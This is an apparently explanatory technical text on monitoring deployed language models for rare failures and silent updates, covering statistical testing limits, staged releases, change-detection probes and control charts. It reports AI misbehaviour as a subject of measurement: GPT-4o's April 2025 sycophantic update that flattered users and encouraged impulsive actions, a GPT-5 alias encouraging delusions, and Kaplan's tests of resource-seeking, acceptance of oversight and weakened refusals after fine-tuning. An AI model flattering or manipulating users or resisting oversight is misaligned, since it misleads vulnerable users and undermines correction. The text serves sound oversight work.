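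### Rates too low to establish by testing

Much lower limits quickly become impractical to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

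Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, programmers removed bugs over six successive versions of a program, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend stays straight far beyond the data.

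Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. A developer makes the same assumption of independent failures by claiming that a model that fails once in 100,000 turns, behind a safety filter that misses one failure in 1,000, will harm users only once in 100 million turns. If the filter tends to miss the same unusual requests that confuse the model, the true rate could be far higher.

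Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure is only 16 days. A chatbot can also answer test prompts on many machines at once, so calendar time is less of an obstacle than it was for flight software. But establishing an upper bound of 1 in a billion on the failure rate still takes 3 billion turns without a failure. If generating and grading each turn cost one cent, an invented figure, testing each update would cost $30 million, and the prompts would still have to represent future traffic.

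Other engineers have replied that most requirements are less extreme. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that standards will omit it for that reason, and that developers who only follow the standards will miss chances to reduce risk. Another reply is to combine testing with evidence from design and verification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles and finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road tests.

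Both replies are sound, but neither justifies a claim of 1 in a billion for today's language models. Testing can establish a limit of 1 in 100,000. Confidence in much lower limits would have to come mainly from knowledge of how the model works, and nobody can yet inspect a large language model as thoroughly as an engineer can inspect a short control program.

### Staged release

A developer can get much larger samples by releasing an update to a small share of users first. If a product handles 100 million turns a day, a new version released to 1% of users would handle a million of them.

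| Failure rate | Failures per day at 1% | At 10% | At full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns will appear about ten times in the first day's million turns. The developer can treat that day as an acceptance test and expand the release only if it produces at most four failures. A version at the limit of 1 per 100,000 would pass 3% of the time, and one that fails a fifth as often would pass 95% of the time.

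These figures assume that the developer grades every turn. If it grades one in ten, it will find about one of the ten daily failures. Comparing versions takes longer, because detecting an increase from 1 to 2 failures per 100,000 turns with 80% power requires about 2.35 million graded turns from each version. Collecting them takes two to three days if the developer grades every turn in two equal 1% groups, and more than three weeks if it grades only one in ten.

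The groups should consist of randomly chosen users, and each user should stay with one version. Volunteers for early access may ask different questions from everyone else, and if a user switches versions during a conversation, each model responds to a history partly written by the other. Some failures also take time to develop. The first day of a 1% rollout is a poor test of emotional reliance because no user has been talking with the new version for a month.

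Staged release limits harm only if the developer can withdraw the update quickly. If the new version fails 20 times per 100,000 turns, each day at 1% of users adds 200 failures, and each day at full release adds 20,000. Very rare failures will usually go undetected in the early stages. For example, a three-day release to 1% of users has only a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100 million turns. Every failure in a staged release happens to a real user, so the method is unsuitable for failures that must not happen even once.

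### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing an update on more turns does not help if nobody counts the failure that matters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company ran automated evaluations of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations focused on malicious users, and hands-on sessions with expert testers. It then A/B tested the update with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

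The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. People often like agreeable answers, so sycophancy could improve the scores meant to reveal a bad update. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this version, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

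OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Releasing the model to all users had therefore taken less time than recognising and reversing the mistake. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its deployment evaluations, and said that behaviour problems such as deception could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy evaluation will not catch the next failure that nobody has thought to measure. The expert testers' unease was the only warning in this case. A developer could make better use of such warnings by requiring someone to investigate them before release, for example by reading a few hundred pairs of old and new replies.

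### Organisations that do not control the model

A company that builds on another firm's model usually can't stage the provider's release or inspect its tests. It can still decide whether to adopt a new version in its own product. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose three tools for this:

- A production contract lists what the model must do in the company's application, with measurable thresholds.
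- A regression suite groups test prompts by the kind of risk they represent, so that a good average can't hide a serious problem in one group.
- A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update for review if any threshold is missed.

In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every JSON file correctly, and commit no security violations. If the update fails, the company can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow, or switch to a fallback model, then test again.

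Chishti and colleagues tried the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times through the web interface. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, but JSON tasks often broke. One model produced JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Changes like these can stop a company's software from working while general benchmark scores improve.

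The trial was too small to measure rare failures. Five runs of 25 prompts could give at most 125 answers. Even if none had a security violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.4%, or 2,400 per 100,000. The bound would be higher if answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent change. Random sampling could easily have produced the same result.

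They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and leave the statistics as an open problem. Acceptance sampling partly solves it. If a gate requires no violations in 300 independent prompts, a model with a 1% violation rate will pass about 5% of the time. A company that wants the same assurance for a 0.1% rate needs 3,000 prompts. The 95% threshold, by contrast, can reject a model that should pass. With 100 prompts, a model whose true pass rate is 96% would fail to exceed the threshold 37% of the time.

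Companies can reduce such false alarms by running the old and new versions side by side and applying McNemar's test to each group of prompts. That requires access to both versions at once. A company that has pinned its software to a dated snapshot can run the comparison before it switches. If it uses an alias instead, the provider may replace the model before the company has run any tests.

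## Detecting unannounced changes in a deployed model

A company that uses an alias may not know that the provider has changed the model, because the name often stays the same across updates. Suppose the model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns, and halfway through an eight-week count a silent update doubles that to 20. The eight-week average of 15 matches neither version's failure rate. To count each version's failures separately, the company needs a record of when the model changed.

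### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered the versions separately through its API, so the study measured how much an update can change a model's behavior but did not detect an unannounced one.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*) that the test contained only primes. They found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In their view, both versions were guessing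 and neither was better at the task.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the larger set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This drop doesn't settle whether the model became worse at identifying primes. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of such numbers are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. But they checked eight of the March answers by hand and found mostly sound reasoning, with seven correct conclusions. The change in behaviour is much clearer than any change in ability. The June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March.

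The coding results also depended on format. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text from the answers, the share instead rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. After the update, a company that fed the answers straight into other software would have seen far more failures, while a programmer who copied out the code would have seen fewer.

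### One API name, two opposite results

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the audit of delusional conversations mentioned in the first section, compared two tests of OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest. In each, another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouragement of delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreement. By early October, helpful behaviour was the more common by a similar factor.

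The results for GPT-4o, tested under its own alias in both periods, hardly changed. This makes it less likely that a change in the test setup caused the reversal. But 280 replies per test are only enough to measure common behaviour, and two tests seven weeks apart can't show when between them the change happened. Dating a change requires frequent tests, so each test has to be cheap.

### Serving randomness and the null test

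Even an unchanged model can answer identical requests differently. Most of the variation comes from random sampling, which an evaluator can largely remove by setting the temperature to zero. The rest comes from the serving software and hardware. Successive requests may go to different chips. A server also processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds intermediate results, a different order gives a slightly different total.

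In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks. The probabilities of the possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages throughout.

A null test compares an unchanged model with itself to measure how much its results vary without an update. The evaluator takes two samples from the model, calculates the difference between them, and repeats this many times. If 5% of the differences exceed 4 percentage points, a threshold of 4 points gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Chen and colleagues ran a simple null test on GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey. Repeating the survey changed 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's, whereas 27% of answers changed between the two versions.

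The two samples in a null test should differ in time and servers as much as the samples in the real comparison will. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, which would not have shown up if both samples had come from one instance. With a commercial API, the evaluator also can't be certain that the model stayed the same during the null test.

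### Comparing distributions of answers

The most widely applicable tests need only the model's answers. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, uses 25 prompts and 50-token answers. The evaluator counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. The test statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the matches within each sample with those between the samples:

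average match within sample 1 + average match within sample 2 − 2 × average match between samples

If answers match at 30% of positions within each sample and 26% between the two samples, the statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. It should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) instead compare features of the text, such as sentiment or variety of words. For each feature they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They divide the significance level by the number of features to allow for testing many at once. Their method distinguished between different language models, which is easier than detecting a small update to one.

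To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models by known amounts. They trained the models on 1 to 512 further examples, deleted some of their weights, or added random noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Model equality testing averaged 0.67 with ten answers per prompt from each version, and it reached 0.9 only when the researchers deleted about half the weights.

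### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These contain much more information than the one token the model happens to choose. Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt, request a single token of output, and repeat this N times in each period. Their statistic is the average absolute difference in mean log probability over all V tokens that appear in the results:

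S = (1/V) × Σ |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

Suppose the means for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.52, −1.10 and −3.15. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, so S, their average, is 0.09. To test whether that is unusual, the evaluator runs a permutation test, which pools the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates S, and repeats. If 3 of 1,000 splits give an S of at least 0.09, the p-value is 0.003.

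This method had an average AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training on one example. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts the model through a small set of added weights. The main limitation is access. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 23% returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

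Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-sample window with the next and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the false-alarm rate in live use is unknown.

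### Prompts where two answers are tied

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity without log probabilities by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, rounding errors determine which of the two the model outputs, so repeated requests produce both. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model nearly always outputs the same token.

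The evaluator finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested, and 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one border input. The search failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning text, because the researchers could not see the first token the model produced.

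The simplest test reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not the other. If k tokens are tied, and the samples contain n₁ and n₂ answers, the false-alarm rate is at most:

k × (1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k × (1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and 3 new ones, the new answers will all be the same token 25% of the time, just as three fair coin flips would all match. With ten new answers, the chance falls to 0.2%. In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged a continuous measure over five prompts. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share, so a move from 50/50 to 100/0 gives a distance of 0.5.

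A 23-day trial on 53 endpoints flagged a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of these alarms matched a public changelog. The provider Together AI had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters, so even a name with a version number did not identify the model being served.

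| | Answer distributions | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Answers | Log probabilities of the first token | First token at very low temperature |
| Test statistic | Maximum mean discrepancy | Average difference in mean log probability | Missing tokens, or total variation distance |
| Smallest change detected | Deletion of about half the weights (AUC 0.9) | One training step | One training step (AUC 0.87) |
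| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| False-alarm rate | Set with a null test | Set with a permutation test; unknown in live use | 25% per prompt for the simple test with three answers; unknown in live use |

### The resolution of behavioural tests

None of these methods measures whether the model behaves worse. Kaplan tests behaviour directly and calculates the smallest change the test can reliably detect. The test has 30 questions about whether a model seeks resources or influence beyond what its task needs, 30 about whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each of the 60 questions has six paraphrases, which Kaplan treats as a single observation.

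The null test worked as intended. Kaplan compared two samples of answers to the questions about self-interest for each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. Whether the method can detect shifts of "a few percentage points", as the paper claims, depends on the model and the questions. For self-interest, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reasoning on and 6.5 to 8 with it off. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 8 to 11 points. For harmful requests, it ranged from 11 to 23 points across both models. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better grader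 would.

Even a resolution of 3 percentage points equals 3,000 failures per 100,000 answers. A failure rate could rise a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 per 100,000, and the increase would still be well below that resolution. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version, and more if the answers are correlated.

A test in one setting can miss a large change in another. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. When 75% of the answers were harmful, the model's rate of desired answers on self-interest was only 1.2 points below that of a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in two small models, so they may not resemble a provider's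 updates. Even so, a company that shortens or disables reasoning to save money should record a new version and retest the model.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of August and September 2025 describes three overlapping faults in the systems that served its Claude models, none of which changed the models' weights:

- From 5 August, the routing error described in the first section affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made it much worse from 29 August, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.
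- On 25 August, a faulty configuration began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply.
- New code deployed at about the same time triggered an error in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for chips. As a result, the model sometimes excluded the likeliest next token.

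Anthropic did not say what share of requests the second and third faults affected. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so customers of the same model had very different exposure to it.

Anthropic began investigating only in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to the traffic change made that day.

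Suppose misrouted requests fail 500 times per 100,000 turns and all others fail 10 times. The overall rate is then about 14 failures per 100,000 turns if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and about 88 if 16% are. A day of hourly probes would probably miss the smaller fault. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, 24 requests would have an 18% chance of including a misrouted one. Anthropic's routing was also sticky, so probes from a single account might never have reached the wrong servers. Using several accounts reduces that risk.

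### A changed model and a changed failure rate

An alarm shows that the model's output has changed, but the failure rate may be the same. In one of the log-probability alarms, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The cause was probably a superficial change in how the model's software splits text into tokens, which may not affect users.

The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. Suppose an update introduces a failure like that of model B in the first section, confined to 1 prompt in 50,000. The update could double the failure rate, yet a test with 1,000 random prompts would almost certainly include none of the risky ones. Log-probability tracking might detect the new weights, but it could not show that this failure had become more common. If the provider had instead loosened a safety filter that acts only on conversations about self-harm, the response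 to the letter "x" would not change, so even the most sensitive probe would detect nothing.

Passing one behavioural test can't rule out an increase in a different kind of failure. In Kaplan's results, after training on correct medical advice, Qwen with reasoning off gave the desired answer on self-interest 5 points more often but refused harmful requests 31 points less often. The 5-point gain disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Kaplan had not planned the refusal comparison, so it needs confirmation.

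### Marking breaks in the series

An evaluator should therefore use change detection to decide where to split the failure counts, and then measure the failure rate on each side. I would do it as follows:

1. Record the full version with every graded turn. This includes the model identifier, interface, hosting platform, system prompt, tools, filters, temperature and reasoning setting. A developer that serves its own model should also record the software build and server group.
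2. Run a null test over at least two weeks, at busy and quiet times and from several accounts. Set the threshold according to how often the test will run. With one test a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per test gives about one false alarm a year.
3. Send cheap probes every hour or day. Each week, also run a fixed set of prompts related to the failures of interest, through the same interface and with the same settings as real users. Alarms on the failure counts themselves, which the next section covers, can catch changes that both miss.
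4. After an alarm, repeat the test with new samples and run the same code on an unchanged open model on your own hardware. If the results for that model have moved too, the fault is probably in the test.
5. Mark the break as the interval between the last normal result and the first abnormal one, and leave turns from that interval out of both counts. If the provider is releasing the update gradually, extend the interval until the results settle.
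6. Start a new count and check the grader on the new version's outputs. If the old version is still available, run a paired test on the same prompts.
7. Correct the dates when the provider publishes better ones. The entries in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, that announced the causes and the fixes date from September, but the postmortem put the start of the first fault at 5 August. A customer would have had to move the break back by about a month.

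The evaluator should keep the counts separate even if the two rates look similar. Suppose there were 12 failures in 150,000 turns before the break and 15 in 160,000 after it, which are rates of 8.0 and 9.4 per 100,000. The ratio of the rates is 1.17, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 2.5. The update may have nearly halved the failure rate or more than doubled it, and pooling the counts would hide that uncertainty.

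## Monitoring failure rates with control charts

A model's output can change without affecting how often it fails, so a developer also has to watch the failure counts. These counts rise and fall from day to day even when nothing has changed. A control chart plots them over time and adds limits that show which rises are large enough to investigate.

The method separates two kinds of variation. Common causes are influences that are always present, such as chance in which prompts enter the day's sample and which words the model draws. Special causes are events that change the process, such as a silent update, a broken safety filter or a new version of the grader. Statisticians call a process with only common causes "in control", meaning only that it is stable. A model that fails 10 times per 100,000 turns month after month is in control even if its developer can accept no more than 1.

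A developer uses a control chart in two phases. In the baseline phase, they collect counts from a period that seems stable, remove any days affected by a known special cause, and calculate limits from the rest. In the monitoring phase, they compare each new count with those limits and investigate any count outside them.

### A three-sigma chart of daily counts

Suppose a developer grades 50,000 turns a day and the model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns. The expected count is 5 a day. If failures are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. The usual limits lie three standard deviations ("three sigma") either side of the mean:

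5 ± 3√5 = −1.7 and 11.7

Failure counts can't fall below the lower limit because they can't be negative, so even a day without failures wouldn't signal an improvement. The upper limit triggers an alarm at 12 or more failures.

A stable process has a 0.55% chance of 12 or more failures in a day, so it crosses the upper limit about once in 183 days. If the counts followed a normal distribution, it would cross about once in 740 days, but Poisson counts have a longer tail on the high side.

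The average run length is the mean number of points until an alarm. It should be long while the process is stable and short once it has deteriorated. Here it is 183 days at the baseline rate. If the rate doubles, the daily count has a mean of 10 and reaches 12 on 30% of days, so the average run length falls to 3.3 days. Individual runs vary widely. Even a stable model has a 15% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days.

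False alarms add up when a developer tracks many kinds of failure. Twenty independent charts like this one would together raise a false alarm about every nine days. If each chart instead waited for 15 failures, false alarms would fall to about one every seven months, but detecting a doubling in any one category would take 12 days on average instead of 3.3.

A single chart of all failures avoids the false alarms but can miss a change in one category. If 20 categories each average 5 failures a day and one of them doubles, the total rises from 100 to 105, an increase of only half a standard deviation. Kaplan found the same problem in tests of model behaviour, where one overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few dimensions.

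According to NCSS's *C Charts*, a guide to statistical software, charts of counts are poor at detecting small shifts and gradual trends. Adding run rules, such as an alarm after nine successive points on the same side of the mean, catches small shifts sooner but also raises more false alarms. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL with a mean count of 25, four such tests together cut the average number of points between false alarms from 443 to 151.

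#### Errors in the baseline

The control limits are calculated from the baseline, so an error in the baseline mean makes them too low or too high. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, a study of control charts in healthcare, warn that limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 baseline points. Even after 25 days at 5 failures a day, the estimated mean is based on only 125 failures and has a standard error of 9%. If the estimate is 4.5 instead of 5, the chart will raise an alarm at 11 failures in a day, and false alarms will come every 73 days on average instead of every 183. If the estimate is 5.5, an alarm will require 13 failures, and the chart will take longer to detect a real increase.

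The limits also have to allow for changes in the number of graded turns. Suppose the developer grades only 10,000 turns on a public holiday and finds 3 failures. That is 30 per 100,000, above the usual upper limit of 23.4. But with so few turns, the expected count is only 1 and the upper limit is 4 failures, or 40 per 100,000, so there is no reason for an alarm. Anhøj and colleagues give a real example from a Danish diabetes clinic. Its patients' average blood sugar appeared to jump in April 2020, but the clinic had seen far fewer patients during the first month of lockdown, and the jump was within the wider limits for a small group.

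### Gaps between failures

Three-sigma limits work badly when the mean count is very small, as SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* points out. If the model fails only 0.1 times per 100,000 turns, the expected count is 0.05 a day and the upper limit is 0.72. Every failure then raises an alarm, about once every 20 days, even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

One solution is to plot the number of turns between successive failures. Hospitals use similar charts for rare infections. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* reproduce an example in which an intensive care unit plotted the days between catheter-related bloodstream infections, because these charts detect changes in rare events better than conventional ones.

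If failures are independent and occur at rate r, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, and the probability of a gap shorter than g turns is:

1 − e^(−rg)

An unusually short gap between failures suggests that the failure rate has risen, and an unusually long one suggests that it has fallen. At 10 failures per 100,000 turns, the average gap is 10,000 turns. Raising an alarm for every gap under 11 turns would give a false alarm about once every 182 days, close to the interval for the daily chart. But if the failure rate doubles, the chance of such a short gap only rises from 0.11% to 0.22%, and the first alarm takes 46 days on average.

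Adding several gaps between failures together makes the chart much more sensitive. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes this version, which plots the time until a fixed number of failures has occurred. If the developer raises an alarm whenever ten failures occur within 41,900 turns, false alarms are as rare as before, and the chart detects a doubling of the failure rate in 3.0 days.

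### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from successive days. If X is the day's failure count, the sum C changes as follows:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + X − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a decision limit h. The reference value k lies between the expected count at the baseline rate and the expected count at the rate the developer wants to detect. For Poisson counts with means λ₀ and λ₁, the best value is:

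k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

To detect a doubling from 5 to 10 failures a day, k should be 5/ln 2, or about 7.2, which rounds to 7. With h = 6, counts of 6, 9, 10 and 8 on successive days give sums of 0, 2, 5 and 6. The chart raises an alarm on the fourth day, although no single count reached 12.

The table compares the average run lengths of the four charts, calculated with limits that give each chart about the same rate of false alarms. These averages apply when the failure rate changes while the sum is at zero or just as a new group of gaps begins.

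| True rate, per 100,000 | Three-sigma daily chart | Single gaps | Groups of ten gaps | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 183 days | 182 days | 182 days | 182 days |
| 15 | 12.6 days | 81 days | 12.7 days | 7.4 days |
| 20 | 3.3 days | 46 days | 3.0 days | 2.6 days |

When the failure rate doubles, the CUSUM is only slightly faster than the daily chart. Its advantage is larger for a 50% increase, which rarely triggers an alarm on any single day but soon accumulates in the CUSUM. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a larger difference for charts that track the gaps between events. In its simulations, when the average gap halved for both of two kinds of event, the average run length was 23 for the adaptive CUSUM and 99 for a simple chart. Both charts averaged about 199 between false alarms.

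Every chart takes longer to detect a change when failures are rarer. If failures are a hundred times rarer and the developer keeps the same limits by counting failures over each 100 days instead of each day, every time in the table is a hundred times longer. The CUSUM would need 260 days to detect a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100,000. A lower decision limit would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms.

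Developers can also update the sum after every turn. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes such a chart for surgery, with an example designed to detect a doubling in the odds of treatment failure. The chart can adjust for each patient's risk, so taking difficult cases does not make a surgeon look worse. A developer could likewise subtract more from the sum on days when users send many risky prompts.

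The delays in the table apply only if grading is immediate. If people take a week to review the grader's flags, an alarm based on their decisions will come a week later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, studied this problem using records of about 590,000 card transactions. Indirect measures detected simulated changes in the transactions but missed changes that affected only which ones were fraudulent. A developer who charts only the mix of prompts would similarly miss a rise in the model's failure rate on the same prompts.

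#### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent days more weight than older ones. With a weight of 0.2 on the latest count:

average today = 0.2 × X + 0.8 × average yesterday

For independent counts, the standard deviation of this average settles at √(0.2/1.8), or one third, of the standard deviation of a daily count. The three-sigma limits in our example are therefore 5 ± 2.24, or about 2.8 and 7.2. Because the lower limit is now above zero, the chart can also detect an improvement. A single day with 12 failures raises the average only from 5 to 6.4, so this chart is better at detecting lasting changes than one-day faults.

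### Overdispersion and Laney's adjustment

These limits all assume that failures are independent and that the underlying rate is constant. In real traffic, failures cluster by user and the rate varies from week to week, so the limits are too narrow. Larger samples make the problem worse because grading more turns reduces sampling error but not the real variation in the rate.

Suppose a model's failure rate averages 10 per 100,000 turns and routinely varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20% of that average. With 50,000 graded turns a day, sampling error is much larger than this variation, so the ordinary limits are only about 10% too narrow. With 5 million turns a day, the expected count is 500 and the ordinary limits are 433 and 567. The actual standard deviation of the daily count is about 102, so around half of all days would fall outside the limits.

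David Laney's adjustment estimates how much the data actually vary and widens the limits to match. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formulas. For day i, let nᵢ be the number of graded turns and pᵢ the share of them that failed, and let p̄ be the average failure rate over the baseline.

1. Calculate the binomial standard error for each day: σᵢ = √[p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ].
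2. Convert each day's rate to a score: zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ.
3. Take the average absolute difference between successive scores and divide it by 1.128. Call the result σ_z.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × σᵢ × σ_z.

If sampling error is the only source of variation, σ_z is about 1 and the limits are the ordinary ones. In the example with 5 million turns a day, σ_z is about 4.6 and the limits widen to roughly 190 and 810 failures.

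Ignoring overdispersion can make ordinary variation look like a problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared the results of 41 medical institutions, using data with an overdispersion factor of 4.39. Ordinary limits marked several institutions as outliers. After a correction for overdispersion, only one was worse than expected and one better. Teams can check for overdispersion before choosing a chart. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids in a hospital network, found significantly more variation than the binomial model predicted and switched to Laney's chart.

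Wider limits also make it harder to detect real deterioration. Suppose clustering quadruples the variance on the earlier chart with 5 expected failures a day. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for such data, the ordinary chart raises a false alarm every 11 days. Setting σ_z = 2 raises the upper limit from 11.7 to 18.4, and false alarms then come every 67 days. But detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 10 days, compared with 3.3 days for independent failures and the ordinary limit. Counting affected users instead of failures would remove much of the clustering and allow narrower limits.

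Laney's method can still underestimate the variation because it uses differences between successive days, which stay small if the rate drifts slowly over several weeks. A weekly cycle in traffic causes a similar problem, and comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks can help.

### Evidence that remains valid however often one looks

Ordinary tests and confidence intervals are unreliable when a developer checks them every day and acts on the first alarm. Li measured this effect on graders by repeating a rolling test at the 5% level after every observation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of assistant replies and 67% of those of summaries. A calibrated method related to the CUSUM raised false alarms on only 8% and 3%, but it needed 60 unchanged streams for calibration and detected a real change of grader in only 8% of runs on assistant replies.

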